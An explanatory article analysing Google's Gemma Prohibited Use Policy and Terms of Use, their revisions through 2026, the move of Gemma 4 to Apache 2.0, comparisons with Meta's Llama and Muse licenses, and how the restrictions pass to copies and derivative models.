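# The Gemma Prohibited Use Policy: Google's use restrictions on open model weights

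## Gemma's license terms from 2024 to 2026

The Gemma Prohibited Use Policy lists what Google forbids people to do with Gemma, a family of language models whose weights anyone can download. Google published the policy on February 21, 2024, the day it released the first two Gemma models, and made it binding through a separate contract, the Gemma Terms of Use. Under that contract, anyone who passes on a covered model must impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. In April 2026, Google released Gemma 4 under a standard open-source license with no such list of restrictions. The older models remain under the Terms of Use.

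### Open weights and the case for restricting them

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with the files and a suitable computer can run the model. Most leading AI companies keep the files on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. Users of such a hosted service never hold the weights. With open weights, the developer publishes the files under whatever license terms it chooses. Anyone can then download, inspect and modify the model, rather than reach it only through the company's own products (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

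A developer cannot take back open weights once people have downloaded them. The operator of a hosted service can filter requests, suspend an account or switch the model off, but a downloaded model can run without any connection to its developer. If Google deleted Gemma from every download page, existing copies would still work. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and built over 100,000 variants by April 2026.

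*Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), a launch-day post by Anne Bertucio of Google's open-source office and Helen King of Google DeepMind, explains why Google attached conditions to Gemma. Open-source licenses, they wrote, give users full creative autonomy to adapt the technology to their own needs, but the same lack of restrictions can raise risks when a user is malicious. Many existing safety tools did not help much because their designers had assumed that the developer controls access and can filter queries. For that reason, Google applied a stricter standard to Gemma than to its proprietary models when it evaluated the risk of abuse. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as cybersecurity and autonomous replication. Google also used the license terms as a precaution, under which "developers agree to avoid harmful uses" by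 using Gemma.

Bertucio and King called Gemma a family of "open models" and deliberately avoided calling it open source. In their usage, an open model's weights are free to access, but its developer sets the terms for use, redistribution and ownership of variants. "Open source" has a fixed definition, which they praised for its requirements on redistribution and derived works and for its rule against discrimination. That rule covers fields of use as well as people, so Gemma's terms, which forbid certain uses, would not have qualified. Bertucio and King also argued that existing open-source concepts do not always carry over to AI systems, which gave Google a principled reason to avoid the label as well.

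### Two documents with separate dates

The Terms are the contract. A person accepts them by using, modifying or distributing Gemma, with no signature needed, though visitors to the model-sharing site Hugging Face must also agree to Google's license before downloading the files that accompany Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 model card*. Section 3.2 of the Terms bars any use that breaks applicable law or that the policy restricts. It incorporates the policy by reference, which makes the policy part of the contract even though it is on a separate web page. Without that reference, the policy would have no contractual force, and the Terms would prohibit little beyond illegal use. The policy also restricts some conduct that is often lawful, such as generating pornography.

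Because the documents are separate, Google can revise one and leave the other alone. It has revised the Terms at least three times.

The launch terms allowed Google to update Gemma from time to time and required users to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". The programmer Simon Willison objected to this requirement on launch day in *Gemma* (2024), arguing that one of the main benefits of running a model yourself is protection from updates that break carefully tested prompts. He then found nearly the same wording in the earlier Stable Diffusion and BigScience Open RAIL-M licenses. The requirement has some logic for open weights, because a developer that cannot recall a faulty model can at least oblige people to move to a better one. But it also obliged every user to keep up with Google's release schedule.

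The duty on users lasted less than six weeks. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024), dated April 1 of that year, kept the first half of the sentence, about Google's freedom to update Gemma, but dropped the half about users. NVIDIA's *Gemma 7B Base*, a catalog page for a converted copy of one of the first models, has an update date of April 16, 2024, but still reproduces the Terms with the duty included.

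The next change was to the definition of "Gemma". Both 2024 versions defined it as the models and weights that Google identified on its Gemma web page. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2025), dated March 24, defines it instead as the models listed in an appendix to the Terms. This matters to anyone checking whether the policy covers a given model. Google could edit the web page at any time without putting a new date on the contract, but the appendix is part of the contract, and a reader can check a model's name against it.

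A year later, Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), dated April 1, opened with a note that the terms apply to the models in the appendix and that Gemma 4 has its own license. The numbered sections did not change. The only substantive differences in those sections across all four versions are the deleted duty and the new definition of Gemma, so the use restrictions and the conditions on redistribution are as they were at launch.

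The policy itself appears never to have changed, although in its first line Google reserved the right to update it "from time to time." The copy of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on the website of the software company Wind River is dated February 21, 2024, as is ScanCode LicenseDB's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy 2024-02-21*, an entry in a public database of license texts. No version with a later date is known. There is no sign that Google edited the text without changing the date, but the matching dates can't rule this out.

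The Gemma Prohibited Use Policy is easy to confuse with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers generative AI inside the Google products and services that refer to it. Google last modified this general policy on December 17, 2024. When Google reworded it, the company said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was simplifying the language and adding no new rules. The Gemma Terms do not refer to the general policy, so its later date is not evidence that Google revised Gemma's list of prohibited uses.

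Google reused Gemma's list of forbidden uses, with slight changes, for Health AI Developer Foundations, a separate line of models for health applications with its own Terms of Use. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dated November 14, has the same four headings as the Gemma policy and nearly the same words beneath them. It bars developers from "access or use" of the models for the listed purposes, where the Gemma policy has only "use", and its ban on dangerous or illegal activities covers promoting them as well as performing or facilitating them. Google did not loosen the items on unlicensed medical practice or automated healthcare decisions, even though these models are meant for medicine. Developers who work with these models have to check the health documents, since a change to Gemma's license does not alter them.

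### Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0

On April 2, 2026, one day after the date on the newest Terms, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that permits use, modification and redistribution and contains no list of forbidden uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, has approved the license. Google presented Gemma 4 as the first Gemma generation to carry it. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* also reports that earlier versions came with a more restrictive license of Google's own.

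Google said the benefits were autonomy, control and clarity. Autonomy meant that researchers and developers could modify the models and pursue their own work "however they see fit". Control meant running the models privately on their own machines, without depending on the cloud. Clarity meant knowing their rights and responsibilities from a familiar text, "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

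Control hardly explains the new license, because people could already run earlier Gemma models on their own hardware. Clarity explains it much better. A company's lawyers probably know Apache 2.0 already, but they had to read Google's custom Terms afresh, along with a policy that Google had reserved the right to rewrite. The "prescriptive terms" Google mentions are almost certainly its own earlier ones.

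In this announcement, Google did not address its 2024 argument that a lack of restrictions raises risks in malicious hands. Reduced capability cannot explain the change, because the new models are much more capable. Google DeepMind's model card *gemma-4-31B* (the descriptive page that accompanies the weights) reports that the largest Gemma 4 model scores 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. The largest Gemma 3 model scores 42.4%, though it ran without the step-by-step reasoning that Gemma 4 used. On a set of competitive coding problems, Gemma 4 scores 80.0% and Gemma 3 scores 29.1%. Google lifted the list of forbidden uses from its more capable open models and left it on the weaker ones. It may have concluded that safety training protects better than a contract, or that the list achieved little while other developers offered comparable models without one, but it gave neither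 reason in the announcement.

The Gemma 4 model card has the words "Apache 2.0" where the Gemma 3 card has a link to the Terms. It does not mention the Prohibited Use Policy. It still discusses misuse for malicious purposes, but the remedies it lists are technical limitations, education for developers and users, and mechanisms for reporting misuse. For guidance on responsible use, it refers readers to the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a set of safety tools and advice that Google first released alongside Gemma in 2024.

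Google DeepMind wrote that Gemma 4 undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as the proprietary Gemini models, and reported major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety. In 2024, Google had claimed to hold Gemma to a higher standard than its proprietary models. By the release of Gemma 4, it had stopped advertising a stricter standard for open weights. This does not establish that Google lowered its standard, because the two statements may describe different tests.

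The new license applies to Gemma 4, but Gemma 3 and earlier generations remain under the Terms, and therefore under the policy, as do the modified models people have built from them. Google reported 400 million downloads and 100,000 variants on the day it released Gemma 4, so the figures almost entirely reflect earlier models. A company that built a product on Gemma 3 in 2025 is still bound by the policy and would have to rebuild on Gemma 4 to avoid it.

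### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta made a similar but less complete change four months after Google. Its Llama models, which it began to release in February 2023, come with custom licenses that differ by version. Like the Gemma Terms, the *Llama 3.2 Community License* is a contract that incorporates a separate acceptable use policy by reference. Unlike the Gemma Terms, it also has a commercial condition that requires a company to request a license if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released that version.

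On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model trained to imitate its larger Muse Spark. Hugging Face (2026) announced it the same day as an Apache 2.0 release. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, calling the release "markedly different from Llama, from a licensing perspective". Her point was that a true open-source license carries no commercial restrictions. She added that the model is still not fully open source, because Meta published the weights without the training data, code and other components. The same is true of any model released only as weights, whatever its license.

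It is unclear whether Muse Glimmer comes with a use policy. Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, a model card for compressed versions of the weights, lists the license as Apache 2.0, which includes no usage policy. The card's trust and safety section recommends, but does not require, that developers deploy the model with additional guardrails suited to their use. However, *Meta AI*, a page from the model-hosting company Baseten, describes the permission to use Muse Glimmer as "subject to its terms and usage policy". Baseten may have meant a separate Meta document, or it may have reused a phrase that fits Llama. Meta's card is the better evidence on the license, but it does not settle whether a separate policy exists.

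Meta also promised in August to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. It released them on October 15, 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model uses a new Muse Model License, not Apache 2.0, "with limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free. Chen (2026) also mentions conditions in the headline *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta's announcement does not mention a list of forbidden uses, but it describes the license only briefly, so it is poor evidence of whether the license contains one.

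Size may partly explain why Meta gave up its custom terms for Muse Glimmer but wrote new ones for Muse Spark Open. Muse Glimmer and the largest Gemma 4 model each have about 30 billion parameters and can run on a single well-equipped machine. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, and Meta needed two high-end Apple desktops to hold it.

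## What the policy forbids, compared with Llama's policy

The policy fits on about one page. People "may not use nor allow others to use" Gemma or Model Derivatives to infringe other people's rights, carry out dangerous or illegal activities, or produce misleading or sexually explicit content. The Terms define Model Derivatives as modified versions of Gemma, works based on it, and models trained on its patterns or outputs to perform similarly.

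The items in the long lists under the bans on dangerous activities and misleading content are only examples, because the Terms define "including" as "including without limitation" and the policy is part of the same agreement. A use can therefore breach the policy without matching any listed item if it is "dangerous" or "malicious" in some other way, and Google did not define either word.

### The four bans

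The first item on Google's list bans generating content that violates the rights of any person or organization. It names only copyright but covers other rights too. It doesn't require intent or knowledge, so on its plain wording, a shop owner who asks Gemma for a slogan and unknowingly gets another firm's trademark has breached the policy. The Terms also make users solely responsible for Outputs (whatever the model generates), so the owner could not blame Google for the slogan.

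The ban on "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities" is by far the longest. It covers content related to child sexual abuse, instructions for making or obtaining illegal drugs and other goods, encouragement of any type of crime, and terrorist or violent extremist content. It also covers spam, scams, phishing and malware. Finally, it bans hatred, bullying, incitement to violence, encouragement of self-harm, tracking people without their consent, and inferring sensitive personal information without legally required consent.

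One item in this ban forbids attempts to get around safety filters or to intentionally make Gemma break the policy. It has no exemption for red teaming, in which researchers provoke a model into bad behavior to find its weaknesses.

The policy forbids users to "generate and distribute" content intended to mislead. The clearest examples are passing off machine-written text as a human's work in order to deceive, impersonating a living or dead person, and making misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health or finance. The same list includes defamation, automated decisions and unlicensed professional practice, although none of these necessarily involves an intent to mislead.

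The last item bans sexually explicit content, including pornography and "sexual chatbots". It is the only ban with an exception, which covers content created for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes. A screenwriter can use Gemma to write a sex scene, but not a recruiting speech for a fictional terrorist, because the ban on extremist content has no artistic exception.

### Wording inherited from Google's own services

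Most of the Gemma policy's text comes from Google's general policy for its own AI services, in the version dated March 14, 2023. That version bans dangerous, misleading and sexually explicit content in the same order and in nearly the same words.

Google made five additions for Gemma: the ban on infringing rights, an item on sensitive personal data, one on defamation, and two on unlicensed professional practice. Most of them have close counterparts in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Both policies include the phrase "infringes, misappropriates, or otherwise violates" in their items on rights, and one of Gemma's two items on unlicensed practice matches Meta's almost word for word. Llama 4 came out in 2025, after the Gemma policy, but Meta already had an acceptable use policy for Llama 2 in 2023. Google may have borrowed from that earlier policy, or the two companies' lawyers may have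 used the same stock phrases.

The text's origin explains some of its odd wording, such as "safety filters." The term makes sense for a hosted service, but someone who downloads Gemma's weights runs the model without any filter unless they add one. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from its training. It is unclear whether retraining Gemma to refuse less counts as circumventing a "filter," though it very likely does if the purpose is to produce content that the policy forbids.

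Copying from more than one source would also explain why unlicensed practice appears twice. Google banned the "illegal or unlicensed practice of any vocation or profession" under dangerous activities, with law, medicine, accounting and finance as examples. It also banned the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession" under misleading content, with nearly the same examples. The repetition matters for interpretation because lawyers often argue that every clause in a contract must have its own purpose, and the second ban seems to have none.

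### Adverse impacts and automated decisions

The item on adverse impacts, also inherited, forbids content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", with special mention of sensitive or protected characteristics. The impact need not be serious or even likely, since "may" is enough, and "unfair or adverse" means that an adverse impact counts even when it is fair. The item would therefore cover an accurate but critical job reference, or a teacher's comments on a failing essay. Google can hardly have meant to forbid these. The mention of protected characteristics suggests that discrimination was the main concern, but the item is not limited to discrimination.

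The policy forbids "making automated decisions in domains that affect material or individual rights or well-being", and gives finance, legal matters, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare as examples. Google listed this rule under content intended to mislead, which seems unrelated.

The item can be read literally, as a ban on all automated decisions in these fields, or narrowly, under its heading, as a ban only on those that involve generating and distributing content intended to mislead. The narrow reading fits the grammar better, but it makes the item redundant, since the heading already forbids misleading content. The policy has other redundant items, which weakens this objection. But the same list includes defamation and unlicensed practice, which suggests that Google did not take the heading very seriously as a limit.

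Suppose a lender uses Gemma 3 to screen applications for small loans. The model reads each application and the applicant's bank statements, then marks the application "approve" or "reject", and the lender's software sends the letter. On the literal reading, every decision breaches the policy, whether it is an approval or a rejection, because finance is on the list of fields. The rejection letters may also breach the item on adverse impacts.

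Adding a loan officer might not solve the problem, because the policy has no stated allowance for human review. The lender could argue that a decision is not automated if an officer makes it. That argument is convincing if the officer reads the file, but much less so if she clicks through 200 recommendations an hour. Google did not say how much human involvement is enough.

On the narrow reading, an honest lender can run the same system without a loan officer, because nobody intends the model's verdicts to mislead. The lender would breach the policy if its letters claimed that a human underwriter had assessed the application. It would also need to read the item on adverse impacts narrowly, as a rule against unfair treatment. On either reading, the Terms separately forbid any use that breaks the law, including illegal discrimination in lending, and the lender needs the legally required consents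 before it processes sensitive personal data.

### What Google changed elsewhere in December 2024

In December 2024, Google moved the automated-decisions item in its general policy from the misleading-content list to the list of dangerous or illegal activities. It also limited the item to decisions in "high-risk domains" that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision". Under this version, the lender could let the model approve loans by itself and have an officer review the rejections.

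Google said this update added no new rules. If so, the company had always understood the old item as a separate rule against harmful decisions that no human supervises, which would rule out the narrow reading and the strictest form of the literal reading. The statement is the best available evidence of what Google meant, but it offers the lender limited protection because it concerned a different policy and the Terms provide that they contain everything the parties agreed. Google left the Gemma item unchanged, and in November 2024, a month before the revision, it had repeated the old wording in its policy for health models.

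Google also dropped the general policy's item on unfair or adverse impacts. It named non-consensual intimate imagery for the first time, and added misleading claims about democratic processes and harmful health practices. In *Google simplifies Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Li says the real novelty was a clause that lets Google make exceptions to any of the bans for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms.

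Gemma's policy still has the older exception, which covers only sexual content but applies automatically to any qualifying work. Exceptions under the revised general policy are broader, but they depend on Google's discretion.

### Llama 4's list

Meta organized the Llama 4 policy under five headings. Users must not violate the law or others' rights, take part in activities that risk death or bodily harm, intentionally deceive people, or fail to disclose known dangers of their AI system to end users. They also must not connect Llama 4 to tools designed to generate unlawful content. Much of the detail overlaps with Gemma's list, including terrorism, child exploitation, harassment, malware, fraud, spam and defamation. The main differences are these:

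| Subject | Gemma policy | Llama 4 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Bans explicit content, with an exception for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes | Bans sexual exploitation, sexual violence, solicitation and illegal distribution of obscene material to minors |
| Automated decisions | Bans them in finance, employment, healthcare and similar fields | No specific item; bans discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in credit, employment and housing |
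| Military use and espionage | No specific item | Bans both |
| Weapons | No specific item | Bans use related to guns and illegal weapons |
| Critical infrastructure | No specific item | Bans use in operating it, along with transportation technologies and heavy machinery |
| Known dangers | No duty to disclose | Duty to disclose them to end users |
| European Union | No special limit | Withholds rights to multimodal models from people and companies based there |

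Gemma's policy has no item on weapons, but its ban on dangerous activities and its item on violence would cover bomb-making. The omission matters more for legitimate work, such as a defense contractor translating repair manuals. Using Gemma 3 for this breaches nothing obvious in Google's policy, while Meta's policy explicitly prohibits military applications. Google's policy is stricter on erotic fiction. A writer who uses Gemma has to argue that the work is artistic, while Llama 4's policy has no general ban on explicit content for adults.

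The Llama policy has a structural problem much like Gemma's. Meta listed critical infrastructure and heavy machinery under activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", which leaves unclear whether safe uses are also forbidden. Klyman (2024) wrote in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that, under the same wording in the Llama 2 policy, Meta could plausibly claim a violation if a robotics company used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot.

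Meta has at least published some answers. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes an electric company that is considering Llama to help manage the grid for the City of Burlington. The company and the city both regard the grid as critical infrastructure. Meta answers that the policy prohibits this use, without considering whether the task is dangerous. A utility may still use Llama for work unrelated to operating its infrastructure, but no government certification lifts the ban.

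The FAQ can also widen the policy. Meta put disinformation under intentional deception, but the FAQ defines it to include false information that misleads people, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Under the Llama 4 terms, a company with its principal place of business in the EU gets no license to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A company based elsewhere may have its EU staff work with these models and may sell the resulting products in the EU, where customers may use them. An EU resident may therefore build with the models as an employee of such a company but not for a personal project.

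Anyone whose plans conflict with Llama's policy can send Meta a detailed request. Meta considers requests "on a case-by-case basis" and names researchers, academic institutions, government agencies and their partners among those who may apply. The Gemma policy and Terms contain no such procedure.

### How typical the two lists were in 2024

Klyman's study shows how these choices compared with those of other developers. He went line by line through the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and recorded each distinct forbidden use, which produced 127 categories. The policies of developers with open weights had 24.5 categories on average, against 20 for the others. Meta's policy for Llama 2 had 44, tied with Stability AI's for the most among open developers.

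Klyman coded Google's general 2023 policy, not Gemma's, so the study gives no exact count for Gemma. Its results still apply to most of Gemma's list because Google reused the general policy's wording. The most common bans were on misinformation and harassment, each in 26 of the 30 policies, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and child sexual abuse, each in 21. Klyman took the higher count for misinformation than for child sexual abuse as a sign that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

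The Gemma and Llama policies both cover these common subjects, and neither forbids political campaigning, which nine startups prohibited. Meta was one of only seven developers to name weapons. Google was one of the few to restrict surveillance, through an item on tracking people without consent that also appears in the Gemma policy.

Some developers of open models banned sexual content broadly, while Meta and the French company Mistral named only prostitution and sexual violence. Klyman saw drawbacks in the broad bans. For example, sex workers could not use a chatbot to answer clients, even though doing so might spare them some harassment. Gemma's ban on sexual chatbots has the same drawback.

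### Llama and the military

Llama has been used for military work even though its policy bans military use. On November 4, 2024, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) names Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the partners. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it for national security missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

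Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not mention the ban, but journalists quickly noticed it. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* described the move as an exception to the acceptable use policy. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, called the timing awkward. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an old Llama model without Meta's permission. Meyer doubted that the announcement was a response to that report, because Meta was unlikely to have gathered so many partners in a few days.

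The Llama 4 policy, which Meta issued months later, still bans "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and makes no exception for any government. Meta's strict answer about the Burlington grid makes it hard to argue that summarizing maintenance documents falls outside the heading because it poses no risk of death or injury, and that argument fails completely for planning operations. The permission must therefore come from outside the policy, either through the case-by-case procedure or through separate agreements with the partners.

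In an April 2024 post with the same title as his study, Klyman described how this can happen. A company in a forbidden industry negotiates a more permissive contract with the developer. Regulators and the public see only the published policy, so they may assume that such use does not occur. Meta at least announced its exception. Klyman noted that OpenAI had instead reportedly deleted the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy in January 2024.

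Meta has since widened the exception, giving access to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom from late 2024. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. A French company that wants to build a multimodal Llama 4 system for its country's armed forces would face both the military ban and the EU limit in the published policy, and Kaplan's announcement mentions neither.

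## How the restrictions pass to copies and derivative models

Many people get Gemma from someone other than Google, whether by downloading a modified version from Hugging Face or by using an app without knowing which model runs it. Google wrote the Terms to cover these people in two ways. The first is a direct contract between Google and every user. The second is a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes the model on to bind the next recipient to the same restrictions.

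### Direct acceptance

Using Gemma, a Model Derivative or a hosted service counts as accepting the Terms. Google defined Gemma as the listed models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", so this includes a copy from a file-sharing site. People can therefore become parties to the contract without having seen it.

Unofficial copies of Gemma circulate. In *Difference from Gemma*, mrfakename asked how one copy on Hugging Face differed from the original and was told that it was the same model, reuploaded for convenience because people had to log in to download the official files. Anyone who downloads such a copy can miss the page where Google asks for agreement to the Terms, but under Google's wording they still accept the Terms when they run the model.

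### The flow-down clause

Under section 3.1, people may distribute Gemma or a Model Derivative only if they:

- write the use restrictions into any agreement that governs the model's use or distribution, "as an enforceable provision"
- notify the next users that the restrictions apply
- give every recipient a copy of the Terms
- put a prominent notice on any files they modified
- include a text file called "Notice" that refers readers to the Terms.

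The restrictions are the Prohibited Use Policy and the ban on illegal use. The notice file can be very short. *Gemma3 / Notice*, on Hugging Face, contains only two sentences, the required one about Gemma and a matching one about Google's health models.

Hosted services are exempt from the notice file but not from the other duties. A company that offers Gemma 3 through an API must still write the restrictions into its terms of service and tell its customers about them. It must also give "recipients" a copy of the Terms. API customers don't receive the weights, but they probably count as recipients because Google's definition of distribution includes hosted access.

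The flow-down clause creates a second contract, between the distributor and the recipient. Google isn't a party to it, so the distributor would normally be the one to enforce it. The Terms do not oblige distributors to monitor their users or sue anyone. But they do forbid distributors to "encourage or permit" violations, and the policy bans both using Gemma for the listed purposes and allowing others to do so. "Allow" more likely means knowingly tolerating misuse than failing to prevent it, because section 3.1 expressly permits publishing a modified Gemma, and nobody could safely do that if they had to prevent misuse of a file they can't control once it is downloaded.

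Mozilla's version of Gemma 2 is an example of compliance. Mozilla packaged the model as a llamafile, a single file that contains both the weights and the software to run them. The accompanying license file covers the weights and the software separately. The part for the weights reproduces Google's Terms of April 2024 and the entire policy, including the text of a bookmarking button on Google's web page. The part for the software contains the software's licenses, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. This separation matters because someone who saw only "Apache 2.0" might assume that it covered the model as well.

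Mozilla's license file makes Google's Terms the license for the weights and gives every recipient a copy, which covers the main duties. Notices on modified files and the separate notice file would have to be elsewhere in the package.

### What counts as a Model Derivative

Modifications to Gemma are the easiest part of Google's three-part definition to apply. They include fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples, and compression, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

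"Works based on Gemma" is vaguer, and Google did not define it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), a study of how Gemma 2 represents emotions, is an example of a cautious reading of the definition. The researchers classed tables of numbers they had computed directly from Gemma's weights as Model Derivatives, and published instructions for regenerating the tables instead of the tables themselves. They treated the model's outputs as free of the redistribution conditions.

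*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study that used Gemma, Llama and other models, avoids the problem by releasing only code and aggregate results. According to its license notes, Apache 2.0 covers Gemma's code but not its weights, and anyone who distributes an adapter, a small file of trained changes to a base model, should follow that model's terms.

The third part of Google's definition goes furthest, because it covers models trained to perform like Gemma even if they contain none of Gemma's weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, often on thousands of answers that the other model wrote. The new model can have a different design as well as different weights. The definition explicitly includes methods based on "synthetic data", meaning training data that a model generated.

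### Outputs and synthetic data

Right after this definition, Google stated that "Outputs are not deemed Model Derivatives". Someone who publishes a million Gemma-written answers therefore has not distributed a Model Derivative and does not have to attach the Terms. But a model trained on those answers to perform like Gemma is a Model Derivative, so the restrictions can apply to it even if its developer got the training text without any notice that they existed.

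Developers have objected to applying the license to models trained on Gemma's outputs. Text doesn't reliably show which model wrote it, and people constantly copy and merge datasets. A developer who uses a public dataset may not know that Gemma wrote part of it, and on a broad reading of the license would then have to impose Google's list of prohibited uses on every user of the new model. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) includes this broad reading in a table, which states that models trained on Gemma outputs become subject to the license.

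That summary leaves out an important limit. The definition covers only training done "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma", so it doesn't cover a developer who trains on some Gemma text by accident. The limit is less helpful to someone who uses Gemma's answers deliberately. Suppose a company has Gemma sort 50,000 customer complaints by topic and trains a small classifier on the results. The classifier is meant to sort complaints as Gemma would, but it can't do Gemma's other tasks. Google did not say whether similarity on one task is enough to meet the definition.

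*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which documents the training of a Tamil language model, mentions an Indian license under which a model counts as a derivative if its developer trained it "substantially" on the licensed model's output. Google's definition depends on the purpose of the training rather than the amount of output used. The *ImpACT License Low Risk* from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), however, has nearly the same wording as Google's on similar performance, distillation and synthetic data.

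Ai2 fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on a mix of data that included text from other companies' models, including Gemma. The model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B*, describes the result as subject to the Gemma Terms as well as Meta's license. The accompanying file, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B / notice.txt*, contains notices for Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. If this labeling is correct, anyone who uses the model has to comply with both Google's and Meta's lists of forbidden uses.

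It is harder to tell whether a second Ai2 model, *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct*, is a Model Derivative. It is built on Ai2's own base model and carries an Apache 2.0 license. But according to a license note that circulates with OLMo 2, the model is subject to the Gemma Terms because its training data includes outputs from other models. If it is a Model Derivative, Apache 2.0 and a short note are probably not enough, because Google requires the restrictions to be included as an enforceable provision. Otherwise, the note is unnecessary. Ai2 may just have been careful, since it had no obvious wish to make OLMo behave like Gemma.

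Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 license removes the problem for that model. Google said it made the change in response to feedback but did not specify which complaints. Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License* quotes an Ars Technica report that linked the switch to developers' frustration with AI licensing. Later in 2026, Willison tried a model derived from Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 and was satisfied that both licenses allowed it. He contrasted this with the "janky additional Gemma Terms of Use" on earlier models.

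### A chain of four users

Suppose A fine-tunes Gemma 3 to answer gardening questions and publishes the new weights with the Terms. B compresses A's model to fit on a laptop and reposts it without the Terms. C downloads B's copy and uses it to write spam. D trains a small model on gardening answers that A's model generated.

**A** accepted the Terms by using Gemma, and the fine-tuned model is a Model Derivative because it modifies Gemma. A complies by making the Terms the license for the new weights, notifying users, marking the changed files and adding the notice file. A may add conditions, such as a request for credit, as long as they don't conflict with Google's.

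B accepted the Terms by using A's model. B's compressed version was another Model Derivative, so B had the same duties as A and breached the Terms by not including them when reposting the model. B probably also breached the license that came with A's weights. Google may terminate its agreement with B, who must then stop distributing the model and delete every copy in B's "possession or control". B does not have to delete the copy on C's computer.

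C got no terms from B, so the flow-down clause failed, and the restrictions can bind C only directly through Google's Terms. Under those Terms, C accepted them by running the model, and the spam violates the policy. Whether a court would hold C to a contract that C never saw is a separate question. A passed on everything Google required, so A is not obviously at fault. B made it easier for C to overlook the ban but may not have known what C was planning.

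**D** is the hardest case. If D ran A's model to produce the answers, D used a Model Derivative and so accepted the Terms. If D downloaded the answers as a dataset, D may never have used Gemma. D could then be a party to the Terms only if the new small model is a Model Derivative and D uses it. This reasoning is circular because it relies on a definition in the contract to show that D agreed to the contract.

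The part of the definition about training also may not cover D, because it refers to the output "of Gemma", and Gemma means the models in the appendix, which do not include A's gardening model. Google probably meant to cover D, since it defined Output to include text from Model Derivatives, but the wording is unclear. D could also argue that the aim was to make a good gardening assistant, not a model that performs like Gemma.

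If D's model still counts as a Model Derivative, D must follow the policy and pass it on with the model. Otherwise, D may release it without Google's use restrictions. Google might be able to rely on copyright instead, but this is uncertain, and Google claims no rights in Outputs. Discussing a different dataset, the Agaram team said that a model is not a copy or adaptation of its training data, but acknowledged that the law is unsettled.

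### Llama's route

Meta also relies on direct acceptance. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a person agrees by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the Llama materials. The license has no phrase like Google's "regardless of the source", and it defines Llama 4 as the models and software that Meta distributes at its own download address. Someone with a reposted copy could argue that this definition doesn't cover it. That argument is weak, because the address more naturally identifies the models than each individual file, but Google's wording rules it out.

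Anyone who distributes Llama 4, or a product or service that contains it, must provide a copy of the license and prominently display "Built with Llama". Copies of the model must also include a notice file with Meta's copyright line. Meta relies on the copy of the license to bind the next recipient to the acceptable use policy, and does not require distributors to write the use restrictions into their own agreements.

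The practical difference is small for A and B, because a developer who publishes Gemma under Google's own Terms has already passed on the restrictions. It matters more for hosted services, because a company that hosts Gemma 3 must put Google's restrictions in its customer contract, while one that hosts Llama 4 can give customers Meta's license without changing its own contract.

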